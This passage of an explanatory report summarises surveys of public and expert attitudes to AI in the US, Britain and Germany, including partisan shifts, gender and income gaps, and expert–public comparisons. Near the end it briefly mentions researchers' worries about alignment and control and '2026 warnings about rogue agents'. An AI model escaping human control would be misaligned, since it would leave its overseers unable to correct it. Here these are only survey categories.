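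One likely reason for the reversal is the change of president in January 2025. In 2024, under a Democratic administration, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under a Republican administration, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely in 2024 to doubt that American companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 this doubt was more common among Democrats (65%) than Republicans (53%).

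The change of president can't explain all of the rise in Democrats' concern, which had already gone from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. People's recollections of how their opinions changed don't help much. The Washington Times (2026) reports a poll in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The Democratic figure is hard to reconcile with the other polls, unless many other Democrats became more negative or people remember their earlier views poorly.

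#### Beliefs about winners and losers

In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues looked for beliefs that could turn AI into a partisan issue. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and who would lose from AI. The questions covered prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis to sort respondents into four groups by their beliefs.

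*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a significant part of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, while others expected better products, lower prices and tools that assist workers. Those who saw a threat tended to support policies that delay job losses, while the optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt.

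Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divided voters by party, and they conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division. But the parties' positions have been unstable. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, had earlier run an experiment with 6,000 people in the same two countries. A summary from the Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy describes American Democrats as generally optimistic about AI, even when it displaces workers, and Republicans as more sceptical when it threatens jobs. If the parties can swap positions within a few years, many voters probably have no settled view of AI that follows from their politics. That may make them easier for politicians to persuade in either direction.

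A single survey can't show whether beliefs about AI shape party loyalties or the reverse. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (June 2026) announced a two-year project to track Americans' beliefs about AI at work, which may help answer this.

#### Left and right in Britain

The British Social Attitudes series has a more detailed measure of political outlook than party. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) uses people's answers to survey questions to place them on two scales, one from left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. It compares the third of respondents at each end of each scale, using the same eight AI applications as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the same net benefit score, which runs from −3 (all concern) to +3 (all benefit).

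| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Police face recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

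In Britain, people on the right were more positive about every use except driverless cars, but the gap was large only where the police, a bank or the welfare system would use AI to judge people. Politics made almost no difference to views on cancer scans. British opinion therefore seems to divide more over who should have power over whom than over the technology itself. Labour was in government at the time, so people on the right weren't simply approving of their own side's plans.

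People on the left and right differed mainly in how concerned they were about AI. Mental health chatbots were seen as beneficial by 36% of people on the left and 35% on the right, but 68% on the left were concerned about them, compared with 59% on the right. Most of the links between political outlook and attitudes to AI remained after Sippy and colleagues adjusted for income, age, education, ethnicity and digital skills, though many were weak. Support for regulating AI was equally high on both sides.

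### Gender, income and education

American women have nearly caught up with men in using chatbots, but they have not become more hopeful about AI. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) shows that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024, compared with 50% and 47% in 2026. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 22% of men and 12% of women in 2024 expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. In 2026, 22% of men and 11% of women expected it to have a positive impact on society.

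The gap between men and women in chatbot use shrank from 11 points to 3 between the two years, while the gap in hope stayed at about 10. Both questions changed slightly over that time, and men still use chatbots more often, with 27% using them daily compared with 20% of women.

Women are also more pessimistic than men about how AI will affect them personally. Among women, 33% expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one, while men were almost evenly divided (27% negative, 29% positive).

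Income makes a similar difference. Among Americans with higher incomes, 34% expected AI to be good for them personally and 24% expected it to be bad. Among those with lower incomes, the figures were 17% and 32%, and 27% weren't sure. In Britain, Sippy and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more positive about all eight uses, after allowing for education and digital skills. Richer people may be more positive because they expect to share in the profits and can better afford to lose a job, but neither survey tested this.

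The evidence on education is less clear. Graduates have more to hope for and more to fear from AI at work, and findings on general attitudes are also mixed. The British analysis found no link between education and views of AI after accounting for income, age, ethnicity and digital skills. Brauner and colleagues cite 2024 research by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks. Better-informed people may notice dangers that others miss.

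Age and ethnicity also affect which uses people like, so a single national ranking of groups from hopeful to fearful would hide differences between uses. Britons aged 55 and over were more positive than younger people about cancer detection and police face recognition, but more negative about chatbots and care robots. Black and Asian people were more worried than others about police face recognition, but more likely to see benefits in chatbots.

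### Does using AI make people hopeful?

People who know and use AI more tend to be more hopeful about it, but not necessarily less afraid. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 29% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI expected it to affect them positively, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. The share expecting a negative effect was 31% in both groups. Those who had heard a lot were half as likely to be unsure (12% against 24%).

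As with the comparisons between countries, this doesn't show whether familiarity or hope came first, and a well-paid office job could encourage both.

Several groups have used AI more without becoming more positive about it. Women nearly caught up with men in using AI but remained less hopeful about it. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, and young adults' concern about AI has kept rising. According to *The Politics of AI*, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, yet Democrats are now the more worried party. Education largely explains this gap in use, which reverses when the researchers also account for occupation and industry.

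National trends can't show whether using chatbots makes people more hopeful about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, while the share hopeful about AI's effect on the country or society stayed at about one in six. But even if starting to use a chatbot made an extra 10 in every 100 new users hopeful, a 16-point rise in use would add only 1.6 points to the national figure (0.16 × 10), too little for these surveys to detect reliably. A few months of bad news could also cancel it out.

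Panel data, which follow the same people over time, would be more informative. Pew Research Center already questions many of the same people repeatedly, although its published trends compare whole samples. A researcher could take people who didn't use chatbots in 2024 and check whether the hopeful ones were more likely to have started by 2026, which would mean that hope leads to use. If the new users then became more hopeful than similar people who hadn't started, use probably leads to hope. Even this comparison could mislead, since someone who started using chatbots because of a promotion might have become more optimistic anyway.

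An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot, then ask everyone about their hopes and fears some months later. Such evidence is still scarce, and researchers would have to measure hope and fear separately, since using a chatbot might increase both.

### Experts and the public

People who build and study AI are much more hopeful about it than the public, as we would expect if familiarity mattered most, though they share many of the same worries. McClain and colleagues compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts in 2024. The experts were US-based authors and presenters from 21 conferences.

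| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 38% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
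| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

On some issues, experts were about as worried as the public, or more so. They were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information, and 56% feared that the government would regulate AI too little, compared with about six in ten of the public. They were also more pessimistic about some occupations. For example, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

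The larger number of men among AI experts doesn't explain their optimism. Among female experts, 36% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 63% of male experts and 22% of men in the general public. Self-interest may explain more, because experts' careers depend on AI. At private companies, 39% of experts doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% at universities. People who dislike AI are also unlikely to choose it as a career, so expertise may not be what makes experts hopeful.

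#### Do experts weigh risk differently?

In the German study of 71 scenarios, Brauner and colleagues found that experts and the public differed both in the risks and benefits they saw and in how they weighed them. The 119 academics surveyed thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In the academics' overall judgement, risk counted for only a third as much as benefit, compared with about half as much in the public's.

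Suppose everyone agrees that a use of AI has a benefit of 20 and a risk of 50. The public gives risk half the weight of benefit, so its judgement would be 20 − 50/2 = −5, while academics give risk about a third of the weight, so theirs would be about 20 − 50/3 = +3. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the use is good even if they agreed on all the facts, and giving the public more information wouldn't necessarily close the gap. However, the weights come from correlations, and each scenario received only about 25 academic ratings, so comparisons of single scenarios are uncertain.

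#### The same worries, but different hopes

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a June and July 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. From a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Researchers and the public differed far more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Some 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public.

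The groups chose the same three harms, but they may not be equally worried about them. The samples also came from different years and places, although researchers in Britain gave broadly the same answers as those elsewhere. Only about 4% of the 99,516 researchers invited gave usable answers. The paper's response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

When asked in an open question for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% of researchers named a threat to humanity's existence, while 10.6% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extreme risks receive. But the 3% excludes anyone for whom extinction was a second or third worry, and a separate 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under our control. The survey also took place two years before the 2026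 warnings about rogue agents.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study in which Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists and members of the public by the risks and benefits they saw in AI.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
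| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The groups differ from those in Bao and colleagues' 2020 survey of Americans, so the 21.2% doesn't show a fall from the 28.5% who were ambivalent then. The scientists were twice as likely to be ambivalent as purely positive, and twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent. Knowing too little about AI therefore can't be the only reason people see both great benefits and great dangers in it.
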